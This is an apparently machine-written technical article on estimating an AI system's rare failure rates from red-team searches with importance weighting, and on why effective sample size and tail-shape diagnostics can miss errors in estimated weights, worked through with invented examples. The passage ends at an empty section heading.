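# Diagnosing unreliable estimated importance weights with effective sample size and tail-shape tests

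## Estimating a failure rate from failures found by a search

Importance weighting estimates an average under one distribution from samples drawn from another. It weights each sample by how much more or less likely it is under the first distribution than under the second. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (Elvira and Martino, 2021) dates the method's first use to 1950, when physicists wanted to estimate the probability that a nuclear particle would penetrate a shield.

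Testers of AI systems use importance sampling because the failures they care about are rare. *Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2018) shows that estimating the probability ε of a rare event by plain sampling, with a standard error of one tenth of the true value, takes about 100/ε draws. For a one-in-a-billion event, that is 10¹¹ draws. A search for failures finds them far sooner but overrepresents them, so testers must weight them down to the frequency they would have in deployment.

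The weights themselves can be unreliable. If a few samples have nearly all of the weight, the estimate depends on those few. Statisticians check for this mainly with the effective sample size (roughly, how many equally weighted samples the weighted ones are worth) and tests of tail shape (how heavy the tail of largest weights is). They designed these checks for weights they could compute exactly. In a failure search, the weights can seldom be computed exactly and have to be estimated with a fitted model, which adds errors of its own.

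### Why the share of failures in a search is not a failure rate

In red teaming, the usual form of failure search, a group of evaluators tries to find vulnerabilities in a system, adapting their attempts to it as they go. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several things that can change what they find: who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use. The list does not include the behaviour of ordinary users. Evaluators still often report the outcome as an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a judge (a person or a program) scored as successful.

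Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that we can't say what quantity this number estimates without stating a distribution over the attackers' goals, a criterion of success and the conditions of attack. Kaur (2026) likewise argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends on the model and also on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, any of which evaluators can change without changing the model.

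A search usually overstates the failure rate, but finding no failures on test prompts doesn't rule out a high rate of harm in deployment. Kaur shows that such a result puts no upper bound on that harm unless some assumption links the two distributions, because all of the harm may come from kinds of prompts that the tests almost never include and users send constantly. Measured distances suggest that this link should not be taken for granted. Kaur compared two public sets of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real user queries from the LMSYS-Chat-1M logs. Average similarity was about 0.18 among the adversarial prompts and about 0.06 between them and the user queries. The comparison covers only ordinary traffic, and real attack traffic might look much more like the adversarial sets.

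Case A, an invented example, illustrates the size of the problem. A system receives three types of prompt, and its users and a red team send them in different proportions.

| Prompt type | Share in deployment | Share in the search | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Borderline | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Hostile | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The system's failure rate in deployment is 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0029. The red team sees failures in 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.123 of its attempts, about 42 times the deployment rate. This gap is expected, because the red team's job is to concentrate on hostile prompts.

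### The weighting identity

Let x stand for a case, here a prompt. The target distribution p(x) is the distribution of cases in deployment, and the search distribution q(x) is the one from which the search in fact drew its cases. Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not, or the chance of failure if the system's response varies from one run to the next. The failure rate in deployment, μ, is the average of f under p. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

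μ = Σₓ p(x) f(x) = Σₓ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · f(x) = Σₓ q(x) w(x) f(x), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The last sum is an average under q, the distribution the search samples from. So the average of w(x) f(x) over search draws is an unbiased estimate of the deployment failure rate. The ratio w(x) is the true weight of case x. For continuous cases, an integral replaces the sum.

In case A the true weights are 0.90/0.1 = 9 for routine prompts, 0.09/0.3 = 0.3 for borderline ones and 0.01/0.6 ≈ 0.0167 for hostile ones. A search of 1,000 attempts finds on average 3 borderline failures and 120 hostile ones. Their weighted count is 3 × 0.3 + 120 × 0.0167 = 2.9, and dividing by 1,000 gives the deployment failure rate, 0.0029. An evaluator might overlook the 3 borderline failures among the 123, but they account for almost a third of that rate.

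Because the identity divides by q(x), it holds only if q(x) is above zero wherever deployment produces failures, that is, wherever p(x) f(x) is above zero. This is the minimal form of coverage, and a search can satisfy it while visiting an important region so rarely that no practical number of draws would include it.

The weights correct only for the mix of cases. Suppose each response to a hostile prompt fails independently with probability 0.2. A red team that sends each prompt ten times and counts it as a failure if any response fails will measure a failure rate of 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89 on those prompts. Weighting the prompts doesn't remove that inflation, nor does it correct for the effects of a stricter judge, a different system prompt or a different sampling temperature.

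Red teams also learn from one attempt to the next, so their draws do not come from one fixed distribution. The identity still holds if q is the average of the distributions of the successive attempts, because the expected value of a sum does not depend on whether its terms are independent. The precision of the estimate does depend on independence, so a standard error that treats the probes as independent may be much too small. Kaur counts an expert's campaign of a hundred probes, each conditioned on the last, as one trial rather than a hundred.

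Case B has a continuous variable in place of prompt types. Deployment draws a number x from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the search draws from N(3,1), and the system fails when x exceeds 3. The true failure rate is the upper tail of the standard normal, 0.00135, while half of all search draws are failures. Owen gives the weights for a pair of normal distributions that differ only in their means, and in this instance they come to

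w(x) = exp(4.5 − 3x).

A draw at the failure threshold has a weight of about 0.011, and every failure beyond it has a smaller weight. A draw at x = 0, the most typical value in deployment, has a weight of 90. The weight w(x) keeps growing as x falls, so there is no largest weight.

### Two estimates from the same weights

Given n search draws and their weights, the ordinary estimate divides the weighted count of failures by the number of draws:

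(1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ).

The self-normalised estimate divides it by the sum of the weights:

Σᵢ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ) / Σᵢ w(xᵢ).

If the search can reach everything deployment can, the true weights average 1 under the search distribution, so the two denominators are nearly equal for a large enough sample.

The ordinary estimate is unbiased at every sample size, but it requires weights on the right absolute scale. Doubling every weight doubles the estimate. In the self-normalised estimate a common factor cancels, so testers can use it when they know p, q or both only up to a constant. Elvira and Martino note that this estimate is biased in finite samples, with a bias that goes to zero as the sample grows. It also needs wider coverage than the ordinary estimate, because q must be above zero wherever p is, including where nothing ever fails.

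The denominator of the self-normalised estimate is the total weight of all attempts, including those that caused no failure. If a red team records only the attempts that caused a failure, this estimate equals 1 whatever the weights are. The ordinary estimate can still be computed from such records, as long as the team also recorded the total number of attempts and the weights are relative to the distribution of all attempts.

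Suppose that in case A the search happens to draw 80 routine prompts instead of 100, and 620 hostile ones instead of 600. The weighted count of failures rises only from 2.90 to 2.97, and the ordinary estimate is 0.0030. The sum of the weights drops from 1,000 to about 820, because each missing routine prompt removes 9 from it. The self-normalised estimate is therefore 0.0036, which is a quarter too high, even though routine prompts never cause failures.

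In case B the self-normalised estimate is much less accurate than the ordinary one. Owen gives a variance formula for each, though the one for the self-normalised estimate is an approximation. For 1,000 draws, the formulas give a standard error of about 6% of the true rate for the ordinary estimate and about 285% for the self-normalised one. Sampling directly from deployment would give 86%. The self-normalised estimate's large error comes from the region below x = 0, far from the failures. Half of deployment lies there but only 0.135% of the search's draws do, so half of the expected sum of weights depends on one or two draws in a thousand.

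According to Owen, half of the draws from the best possible search for a self-normalised estimate would be failures. Case B's search meets this condition, but its other draws cluster just short of the failure threshold when they should resemble the bulk of the deployment distribution.

The ordinary estimate is therefore better for a rare failure whenever the scale of the weights is trustworthy. Estimated weights often have an unreliable scale, and analysts who normalise for that reason make their estimate depend on the non-failing cases, which is the dependence that ruins the estimate in case B.

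### Exact weights and estimated weights

Testers can compute p and q for every case when both distributions are language models. A language model assigns a probability to each token (word or word fragment) given the text before it, and the probability of a whole response is the product of these probabilities. The weight of a response is therefore the product of the token-by-token ratios.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) hold the prompt fixed and sample responses from an altered copy of the model. They push the copy towards harmful output by adding a vector to its internal activations, and they mix some of the original model's token probabilities into the copy's so that it can produce every response the original can. The scale of the importance weights is exact, so the ordinary estimate applies, and the results mostly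 agree with direct sampling. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter the model's parameters instead and estimate the probability of events as rare as one in a billion.

Importance weights can vary widely even when they are computed exactly. Yang and colleagues point out that modest discrepancies at single tokens accumulate over a long response. Two hundred tokens with a ratio of 0.97 each give a weight of about 0.002, and two hundred with a ratio of 1.03 give about 370. The variance of the estimate may therefore be enormous, which is the problem the standard diagnostics address.

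Prompts can have exact weights too, if someone specifies their distribution. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) draw each token of the prompt independently from a stated distribution and estimate how often a small model's top choice for the next token is a particular rare one. In one of their search methods, q is also a product over tokens, so the weight can be computed directly. In the other, q is proportional to p times an exponential of the model's score for the rare token, and the constant of proportionality is infeasible to compute. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) tilt a model's responses towards extreme values of a measured property, using several strengths of tilt. Each strength has its own unknown constant, and they estimate the constants together by solving simultaneous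 equations. In both studies, the formula for the weights is exact except for a few unknown constants.

In a typical red-team exercise, the importance weights are much harder to compute. The prompts come from people, or from an attack program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to the target model's answers. Even if that program is a language model, computing the probability of its final prompt would require summing over every exchange that could have led to it, which is infeasible. For deployment, there is no formula for a prompt's probability, only a log of prompts that users sent. Angell and colleagues leave a model of users' everyday prompts to future work. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post from the Alignment Research Center about Wu and Hilton's study, suggests letting a separate generative model define the input distribution. This would make p computable,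 but p would then describe the generative model's prompts, which may differ from those users send.

Only two samples are available, one from the search and one from deployment. A weight model is any procedure that uses them to estimate a weight ŵ(x) for each search case.

### Fitting densities

The most direct weight model fits a density to the search samples and divides p by this fitted q. If testers don't know p, they fit a second density to the deployment log and use it in place of p. In kernel density estimation, the textbook method, the fitted density is an average of small bumps, one centred on each sample. *KMM-CP* (2026), a paper on prediction when test data differ from calibration data, notes that this method performs badly in moderate or high dimensions, and a numerical representation of a prompt commonly has hundreds of dimensions.

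Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, use neural networks for the fitting. They convert coding prompts to vectors with the language model BERT, then train one autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input) on the prompts of an existing benchmark and another on those of a new one. The weight is the ratio of the two fitted probabilities. After capping extreme weights, they predict a model's score on the new benchmark from its results on the old one. Across four models and nine benchmarks, the average error for code correctness was 1.1%. This is encouraging for common outcomes but is little evidence that the method works for rare ones, since a failure rate of 0.0029 is smaller than that error.

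Dividing by the fitted q is the weak point, because q is small and uncertain where the search seldom went. If q is fitted as 0.001 when its true value is 0.002, the weight doubles. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, report that fitting two densities and dividing them performs poorly in practice, and they prefer methods that estimate the ratio directly.

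### Converting a classifier's odds

One such method trains a classifier to tell deployment cases from search cases. *Your copula is a classifier in disguise* (2024) sets out the procedure: label every case from p with a 1 and every case from q with a 0, pool them, and train a model to output the probability η(x) that a case with features x has the label 1. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) traces the idea back to work by Qin in 1998. Bayes' theorem makes the odds η/(1 − η) of a perfect classifier equal to p(x)/q(x) times the ratio of the two sample sizes. Undoing that last factor gives the weight:

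ŵ(x) = (number of search cases / number of deployment cases) · η(x)/(1 − η(x)).

If case A has 10,000 logged deployment prompts and 1,000 search prompts, the pool holds about 9,000 routine prompts from deployment and 100 from the search. The odds that a routine prompt came from deployment are therefore 90, and multiplying by 1,000/10,000 gives the true weight of 9. Borderline prompts have odds of 900 to 300 and a weight of 0.3, and hostile prompts have odds of 100 to 600 and a weight of 0.0167. An analyst who forgets the sample-size factor makes every weight ten times too large. The ordinary estimate then becomes 0.029, while the self-normalised estimate does not change.

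In case B, with samples of equal size, the logarithm of the true odds is 4.5 − 3x. Logistic regression fits exactly this linear form, but few real problems have linear log odds.

Researchers have applied the method to a related problem involving language models. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes a classifier that distinguishes customer profiles written by a language model from those of a firm's real customers, and converts its scores into weights that make the set of generated profiles resemble the real one.

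A classifier can separate the two samples almost perfectly and still give bad weights, because the weights depend on the predicted probabilities themselves and not on their order. The right probability for a routine prompt in the pooled sample above is 0.989. A classifier that outputs 0.995 is off by only 0.006, but this raises the weight from 9 to 19.9. *KMM-CP* identifies this sensitivity to calibration, along with highly variable weights when the two samples overlap little. A failure search is likely to produce little overlap, because it finds failures by moving away from ordinary usage.

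### Balancing chosen features

The remaining approach solves for the weights directly, without modeling the densities or the odds. The analyst chooses some features of a case, such as its length, its language or whether it mentions a weapon, and finds non-negative weights that make the search sample's weighted feature averages match the averages in the deployment log. Kernel mean matching does this for a very large set of features, defined implicitly by a kernel function (a measure of similarity between two cases). *Condition Number Analysis of Kernel-based Density Ratio Estimation* (2009) explains that this method gives each sampled case a weight without density estimation. With a rich enough kernel and unlimited data, the solution is the true weights.

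A short list of features gives no such assurance. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) warns that matching finitely many averages may not give the true ratio, however much data there is. Suppose the analyst in case A balances only one feature, whether a prompt is hostile, and gives all other prompts a common weight. Hostile prompts get their correct weight of 0.0167. Routine and borderline prompts both get a weight of 0.99/0.4 = 2.475, but their true weights are 9 and 0.3, respectively. The chosen feature is perfectly balanced, yet the estimated failure rate is 0.0094, more than three times the true rate.

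In case B one feature can be enough. If the analyst restricts the weights to the form exp(a + bx) and requires them to average 1 and to bring the mean of x to 0, the only solution is a = 4.5 and b = −3, which gives the true weights. This works because the true weights happen to have the assumed form, and an analyst working from two samples of prompts has no guarantee that they do.

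## What changes when the weights are estimated

A tester who has fitted a weight model uses ŵ(x) in place of w(x) in the weighting identity. The formulas for the estimates and the diagnostics stay the same, but the failure-rate estimate has a second source of error that a larger search does not reduce.

### Sampling noise and weight error

Suppose the tester fitted the weight model beforehand, on data other than the search draws it will weight, so that ŵ is a fixed function. The error of the ordinary estimate then splits into two parts:

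(1/n) Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ) f(xᵢ) − μ = [(1/n) Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ) f(xᵢ) − Σₓ q(x) ŵ(x) f(x)] + Σₓ q(x) (ŵ(x) − w(x)) f(x).

The bracketed term is sampling noise, the gap between the average over n draws and the average over infinitely many. Its typical size shrinks as 1/√n. The last sum is the weight error, which is the average of ŵ − w under q, counted only where the system fails, and it does not contain n.

Suppose the weight model in case A is right about routine and borderline prompts but gives hostile prompts a weight of 0.05, three times the true 0.0167. The weight error adds 0.6 × (0.05 − 0.0167) × 0.2 = 0.004, so the ordinary estimate converges to 0.0069 when the true rate is 0.0029. Its standard error is about 0.0007 with 1,000 search draws and about 0.00007 with 100,000. With 100,000 draws, the tester reports a 95% interval from 0.0068 to 0.0070, far above the true rate.

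The self-normalised estimate has the same two parts once ŵ is divided by its average under q. That average is 1.02 here, so the estimate converges to 0.0069/1.02 ≈ 0.0068. Normalising changes little because it corrects only the overall scale of the weights, and the error here is almost entirely in their relative sizes across prompt types.

### The distribution that estimated weights describe

Estimated weights always reweight the search sample to some distribution, but it may not be the deployment distribution. This distribution, the pseudo-target p̂, is proportional to ŵ(x)q(x). With the tripled weight in case A, it consists of 88.2% routine, 8.8% borderline and 2.9% hostile prompts, compared with 1% hostile prompts in deployment. Its failure rate is the 0.0068 just computed.

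Dividing ŵ by its average gives exactly the ratio p̂/q. If a tester's users really did send 2.9% hostile prompts, these same weights would therefore be exactly correct, and the tester would compute the same effective sample size and tail shape. Both diagnostics describe how precisely the sample estimates the failure rate under p̂, but not how far p̂ is from p.

*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) states, for a related problem, that no procedure using only the sample and the estimated weights can distinguish the intended target from the pseudo-target. A tester needs outside information, such as deployment data to compare with the reweighted sample.

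Case B shows how a weight model that corrects too little can raise the effective sample size. Suppose the fitted log weights have a slope of −2.7 where the true slope is −3. The pseudo-target is then N(0.3, 1), whose failure rate is 0.0035, about 2.6 times the true 0.00135. The pseudo-target is also closer to the search distribution N(3, 1) than the deployment distribution is, so the fitted weights vary less than the true weights. In large samples, their effective sample size, as a share of the draws, is more than five times that of the true weights.

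True weights average 1 under q when coverage is complete, so the average of ŵ can serve as a check. In case A the estimated weights average 1.02, but with 1,000 draws the standard error of that average is about 0.08, so the difference from 1 is too small to detect. Many weight models also force the average to 1, and the self-normalised estimate does not depend on that average.

### A theorem from conformal prediction

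So far we have assumed that the tester fitted ŵ on separate data. In practice, the fitting sample usually includes the search cases, so ŵ depends on the draws it weights. Pournaderi (2026) proves in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* that this dependence is harmless to first order.

For each model prediction, conformal prediction produces a set of answers meant to contain the right one with a chosen probability. It bases these sets on a cutoff for the prediction error, which it finds using held-out calibration cases. If the calibration cases have a different mix from the cases the model will be used on, the method weights them by w. At each possible cutoff, it computes the weighted share of calibration cases whose error is below the cutoff. This share is a self-normalised estimate, with "error below the cutoff" in place of "failure".

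The theorem compares two errors. The first is the estimate with fitted weights minus its value under the pseudo-target, and the second is the estimate with true weights minus its value under the real target. The difference between these errors, multiplied by √n, tends to zero at all cutoffs simultaneously. In large samples, the total error of the estimate with fitted weights therefore equals the noise that true weights would have produced plus the gap between the pseudo-target and the real target.

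The result requires the fitted weights to approach the true weights in mean square. Both must also belong to a class of functions that is not too rich and whose upper envelope has a finite mean square under q. Pournaderi's conditions hold for the odds of a logistic classifier with bounded features and coefficients, provided that the true weights have this form.

The theorem also applies to the self-normalised failure rate, because a failure indicator can serve as the error score with a cutoff between 0 and 1. This extension is a derivation, and Pournaderi ran no experiment on failure searches. The theorem assumes independent draws, which an adaptive red team does not produce. It also leaves out terms that are small compared with 1/√n. With 1,000 draws, 1/√n is about 0.03, ten times the failure rate in case A, so the approximation may be poor until the sample contains many failures.

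The theorem also does not cover a lasting error like the tripled weight, because it assumes that ŵ converges to w. Pournaderi's earlier paper does cover such an error, provided ŵ comes from separate data. Its error bound is the sum of a sampling term, computed as if the pseudo-target were the target, and a bias Δ, the largest difference between the score distributions under the target and the pseudo-target. More calibration cases reduce the sampling term but not Δ.

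### Small weights on the failures

The effective sample size (ESS) is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. As the number of draws grows, the ESS as a share of the draws approaches the square of the mean weight divided by the mean of the squared weights. In case A, this share is 1/8.127, or 12.3%, with the true weights and 1.02²/8.1285, or 12.8%, with the hostile weight tripled. Tripling that weight more than doubles the estimated failure rate but raises the ESS share by half a percentage point.

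This stability is due to the routine prompts, which make up a tenth of the search but contribute 8.1 of the average squared weight of 8.127. Hostile prompts contribute only 0.0002 with the true weight and 0.0015 with the tripled weight, although nearly all of the failures in the search come from them.

Larger errors do not trigger a warning either. If the weight on hostile prompts is ten times too large, the self-normalised estimate is 0.019 and the ESS rises to 14.6% of the draws, because increasing the smallest weights makes the weights more equal. If the weight model gives hostile prompts a weight of zero, the estimate falls to 0.0009, less than a third of the true rate, while the ESS falls only to 12.1%. The second error is more dangerous in a safety evaluation because it understates the true rate.

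This pattern arises because a failure search is designed to oversample failures, which gives them small weights. In case B, a failure's weight is at most 0.011, while a typical deployment case's is 90. Effective sample size uses squared weights, which makes a failure's contribution negligible beside that of a typical deployment case, and tail-shape tests use only the largest weights in the sample. Both standard diagnostics therefore depend mostly on cases that do not fail, even though the accuracy of the ordinary estimate depends entirely on the failures.

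### Errors that matter and errors that do not

Weights with large errors can also give a correct failure rate. If ŵ is scaled to average 1 under q, as w does, then ŵ − w averages zero, and the weight error in the failure rate equals the covariance under q between ŵ − w and f. This covariance is zero when ŵ − w has the same average on failing and non-failing cases.

Suppose a weight model in case A assigns a weight of 17 to half of the routine prompts and 1 to the other half, perhaps because of their length. The correct weight is 9 for all of them. Neither half contains any failures, so the estimate is still correct.

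| Weights in case A | Average absolute weight error | Self-normalised estimate | ESS as share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0 | 0.0029 | 12.3% |
| Hostile weight tripled | 0.04 | 0.0068 | 12.8% |
| Routine weights split into 17 and 1 | 0.8 | 0.0029 | 6.9% |

The values are for large samples, with the weights scaled to average 1. The split weights have about twenty times the average error of the tripled ones, and they nearly halve the ESS. The lower ESS correctly reflects the noise they add to the self-normalised estimate. But ESS does not measure bias, and a tester who used it to choose between the two weight models would choose the tripled weights, which are biased.

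Pournaderi found a similar contrast in a simulation with five input variables, only one of which had different distributions in the source and target. The average absolute error was 0.69 for a kernel density ratio fitted to 1,000 cases from each side and 0.04 for a logistic classifier fitted to 4,000 from each side. But the discrepancy Δ, measured on the scale of the prediction scores, was about 0.003 for the kernel ratio and 0.005 for the classifier, both near the limit of what the simulation could resolve. Most of the kernel ratio's error was in directions that did not affect the scores.

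The kernel ratio was still unusable for this purpose. Its largest weight was about 36, while the true maximum was 4.07, and a weight that large required a safety margin greater than the entire 10% error rate the user would accept.

A discrepancy of 0.003 is small next to an error rate of 10%, but it is as large as the entire failure rate in case A. General accuracy guarantees for ŵ have the same problem. The bias is at most the total variation distance between target and pseudo-target, which is half the average absolute weight error. For the tripled weight, that distance is 0.019. A weight model that misplaces less than 2% of the probability is good by most standards, but the bound still allows a bias almost seven times the true failure rate. Estimating a rare failure rate therefore requires a weight model that is accurate on the failing cases specifically, not just overall.

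### When estimated weights beat the true ones

Estimated weights can give more accurate estimates than true weights, which seems to contradict the findings above. *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score* (Hirano, Imbens and Ridder, 2003) includes an example in which each person's outcome is recorded with a known probability of one half, so the true weight of a recorded outcome is 2. The estimated weight is 1 divided by the share of outcomes recorded in that person's group. If every outcome equals 1, the true weights give an average of twice the recorded share, which varies from sample to sample, while the estimated weights give exactly 1.

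The same correction works in case A. The earlier example of an uneven search had 80 routine and 620 hostile prompts where 100 and 600 were expected, and the self-normalised estimate with true weights was 0.0036. If the tester instead divides the deployment shares by the observed search shares, the routine weight becomes 0.90/0.08 = 11.25 and the hostile weight 0.01/0.62 ≈ 0.0161. With 3 borderline failures and 124 hostile ones, both estimates now equal 0.0029. The new weights are correct for the mix of prompts in this sample, even though they are wrong for q.

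Henmi, Yoshida and Eguchi (2007), in *Importance Sampling Via the Estimated Sampler*, proved more generally that fitting the sampling distribution by maximum likelihood within a parametric family gives a lower large-sample variance than using the true distribution. In reinforcement learning, Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, used data generated by one decision rule to estimate how well another would perform. They replaced the first rule's known action probabilities with probabilities fitted to the same data. This often gave a lower mean squared error than using either the true probabilities or probabilities fitted to a separate data set.

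These gains are consistent with the error decomposition. When a tester fits the weights on the same draws the weights will be applied to, the weight error varies with those draws and can cancel part of the sampling noise, which reduces variance. This cancellation does not correct the error from a systematically wrong model, and the proofs all exclude such a model. Hanna and colleagues show that their estimator converges to the right value if the fitted class contains the true rule. Even then, the estimator has some bias in finite samples, the variance result holds only in large samples, and a very flexible model may overfit and raise the variance.

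Hirano and colleagues let the model become more flexible as the sample grows, but they need other assumptions. The probability of being recorded must be bounded away from 0 and 1, and it must have at least seven continuous derivatives for every input variable, so seventy for ten variables. In a failure search, the first condition would correspond to weights with fixed upper and lower limits. Case B and any search that moves far from ordinary usage violate this condition.

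The deployment log also needs to be large. Pournaderi's experiment used a Gaussian shift, 2,000 calibration cases and a weight model of the correct form. Compared with using true weights, reusing the calibration cases for the fit lowered the variance by about 3% when the target sample was four times as large, but raised it by about 11% when the target sample was a quarter of the size. Fitting on an independent source sample always raised the variance.

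Case A has a similar threshold. With 1,000 search draws, the log must contain roughly 5,300 prompts before estimated weights outperform true ones in the self-normalised estimate. True weights give that estimate a standard error of about 0.00061. If the tester knows the deployment shares and counts only the search shares, the standard error falls to 0.00054, which is no better than the ordinary estimate with true weights. If the tester must also count the deployment shares, the standard error is 0.00058 with a log of 10,000 prompts and 0.00083 with a log of 1,000.

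The conditions are harder to meet for attacks that unfold over many steps. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025) confirms the large-sample gain for sequences of decisions, but the remaining error term in its theorem grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) bounds the effect of a given relative error in the fitted action probabilities, and that bound also grows exponentially. This growth occurs because the errors multiply across steps. If the fitted probability is 10% too low at each of 20 steps, the final weight is about eight times its correct value.

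### Learned proposals and unknown proposals

Much of the literature on estimated densities in importance sampling concerns a different procedure, in which the weights remain exact. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann, 2026) analyses this procedure, which has two stages. A tester first fits a density q̂ to a preliminary sample, then draws a new sample from q̂ and weights each draw by p/q̂. This ratio is the true weight because the new draws come from q̂.

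A bad fit then reduces precision. If q̂ covers the target, the ordinary estimate remains unbiased however poorly q̂ matches the distribution it was meant to imitate, but the weights may vary wildly. Aeckerle-Willems and colleagues derive bounds that separate the effect of the fitting error from the noise in the final sample. They also consider mixing a fixed, broad distribution into q̂ so that its tails cannot become too thin. Effective sample size and tail shape suit this setting because they measure how variable the weights are.

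When q is unknown in a failure search, the tester fits q̂ afterward and weights the draws from q by p/q̂. The formula is the same as with a known q, but the result can be very different. Suppose that in case A a density model fits the search shares of routine and borderline prompts correctly but gives hostile prompts a share of 0.2 instead of 0.6. It spreads the remaining 0.4 over kinds of text that neither the red team nor the users ever send. The weight of a hostile prompt is then 0.01/0.2 = 0.05.

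If the tester draws 1,000 new prompts from this model, about 200 are hostile and 40 of those fail. Their weighted count is 40 × 0.05 = 2, the borderline failures add 0.9, and the estimate is the correct 0.0029. If the tester applies the same weights to the original 1,000 draws, the hostile weight is three times too large, so the 120 hostile failures count for 6 instead of 2 and the ordinary estimate is 0.0069.

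A tester who can sample from the fitted model has good reason to do so and to run the system on the new prompts, because this removes the error in q. Any error in p remains, and a tester with only a deployment log still has to estimate p.

### Bootstrapping the whole procedure

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary between samples by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement. When the weights are estimated, there are two ways to run it. The simple version resamples the search cases and keeps each case's original weight. The full version resamples the search cases with their outcomes and, separately, the deployment log, then refits the weight model and recomputes the estimate each time.

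Pournaderi proves that the full bootstrap reproduces the large-sample variance when the weight model is parametric and correctly specified. The simple bootstrap converges to the variance of an estimate that uses the true weights, so it misses any variance that fitting the weights adds or removes. In one experiment with 2,000 calibration cases and a target sample of 500, the actual variance was 0.260. The simple bootstrap estimated it at 0.147 on average, and the full one at 0.248. A safety margin designed to fail in 10% of samples failed in 16.8% with the simple bootstrap and 10.2% with the full one.

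Heavy-tailed weights reduce this accuracy. Under the Gaussian shift, with a target sample of 125, the margins failed 16.9% and 12.9% of the time. A few large weights determine the bootstrap's variance estimate, and Pournaderi found that samples with a large error tended to produce a small variance estimate.

For an adaptive red team, the bootstrap should resample whole campaigns instead of single prompts.

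Neither version of the bootstrap can detect a systematic error, because every refit repeats it. The earlier analyst, for example, balances only whether a prompt is hostile and gives all other prompts a common weight. With 100,000 search draws and a log of the same size, the refitted estimates cluster around 0.0094, with a 95% interval of about 0.0086 to 0.0103. Each resample contains the same mixture of routine and borderline prompts, and each refit fails to separate them.

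Known limits on the true weights can bound this error. Pournaderi shows how to keep a conformal guarantee when each true weight lies between known bounds, by always using the less favourable bound. Similarly, a tester can get an upper limit on the failure rate by giving failing cases their highest possible weight and other cases their lowest. If the tester in case A knows only that the hostile weight is within a factor of three of 0.0167, the failure rate lies between about 0.0015 and 0.0069, apart from sampling noise. The factor of three has to come from knowledge about deployment, because it cannot be derived from ŵ.

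## Effective sample size

In symbols, the effective sample size of n weighted draws is

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

The effective sample size (ESS) equals the number of draws, n, when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single draw has nearly all of the weight. Owen estimates the chance that a ten-task software project with random task times takes more than 70 days, when the average is about 18. His first attempt made every task four times as long on average and produced an ESS of 4.9 from 10,000 draws, with one draw having 43% of the weight.

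Some analysts reject estimates whose ESS is too low. Zenati, Bietti and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions*, use decisions logged under one rule to estimate how well another would perform. Following a recommendation by Owen, they discard any estimate whose ESS is below 1% of the number of draws. They varied this threshold in synthetic tests, where they knew which rules were better. Low thresholds changed nothing, while higher ones removed bad rules but eventually rejected good ones too.

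### Deriving the formula

Kong defined ESS in a 1992 technical report as a ratio of variances. It is the number of direct draws from the target distribution needed to estimate the quantity of interest as precisely as the self-normalised estimate does with n weighted draws. That number is usually impossible to compute, so Kong approximated it. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018), Elvira, Martino and Robert reconstruct the full derivation and list its assumptions.

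Write E_p and E_q for averages under the target and search distributions. The derivation starts by ignoring the finite-sample bias of the self-normalised estimate. It then replaces the estimate, a ratio of two random sums, by a linear approximation (the delta method). For independent draws from a single q, this gives

variance ≈ (1/n) E_q[w²(f − μ)²] = (1/n) E_p[w(f − μ)²].

The two expressions are equal because one factor of w turns an average under q into an average under p. With n direct draws from deployment, the variance would be (1/n) E_p[(f − μ)²].

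The next approximation replaces the average of a product by the product of the averages:

E_p[w(f − μ)²] ≈ E_p[w] · E_p[(f − μ)²].

This drops the covariance under p between the weight and the squared deviation (f − μ)². The factor containing f now cancels from the ratio of variances, leaving

ESS ≈ n / E_p[w] = n / E_q[w²].

This is the population ESS. Kong, Liu and Wong acknowledged in 1994 that nothing guarantees the dropped term is negligible, but they liked that the result does not involve f. The sample formula then replaces E_q[w²] with the sample average of the squared weights and divides by the square of the average weight, in case the weights are not on the right scale. Elvira and colleagues did not find this last step in Kong's report or the 1994 paper, and the only earlier account they know of is a blog post by Robert.

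Owen gives a shorter derivation. If the weights are fixed numbers and the outcomes are independent with a common variance σ², the weighted average has variance σ² Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)², which is σ²/ESS. He adds that the weights are not fixed, because a draw's weight and outcome both depend on the same x. This dependence is strong in a failure search because failures have small weights.

### A false alarm in case B

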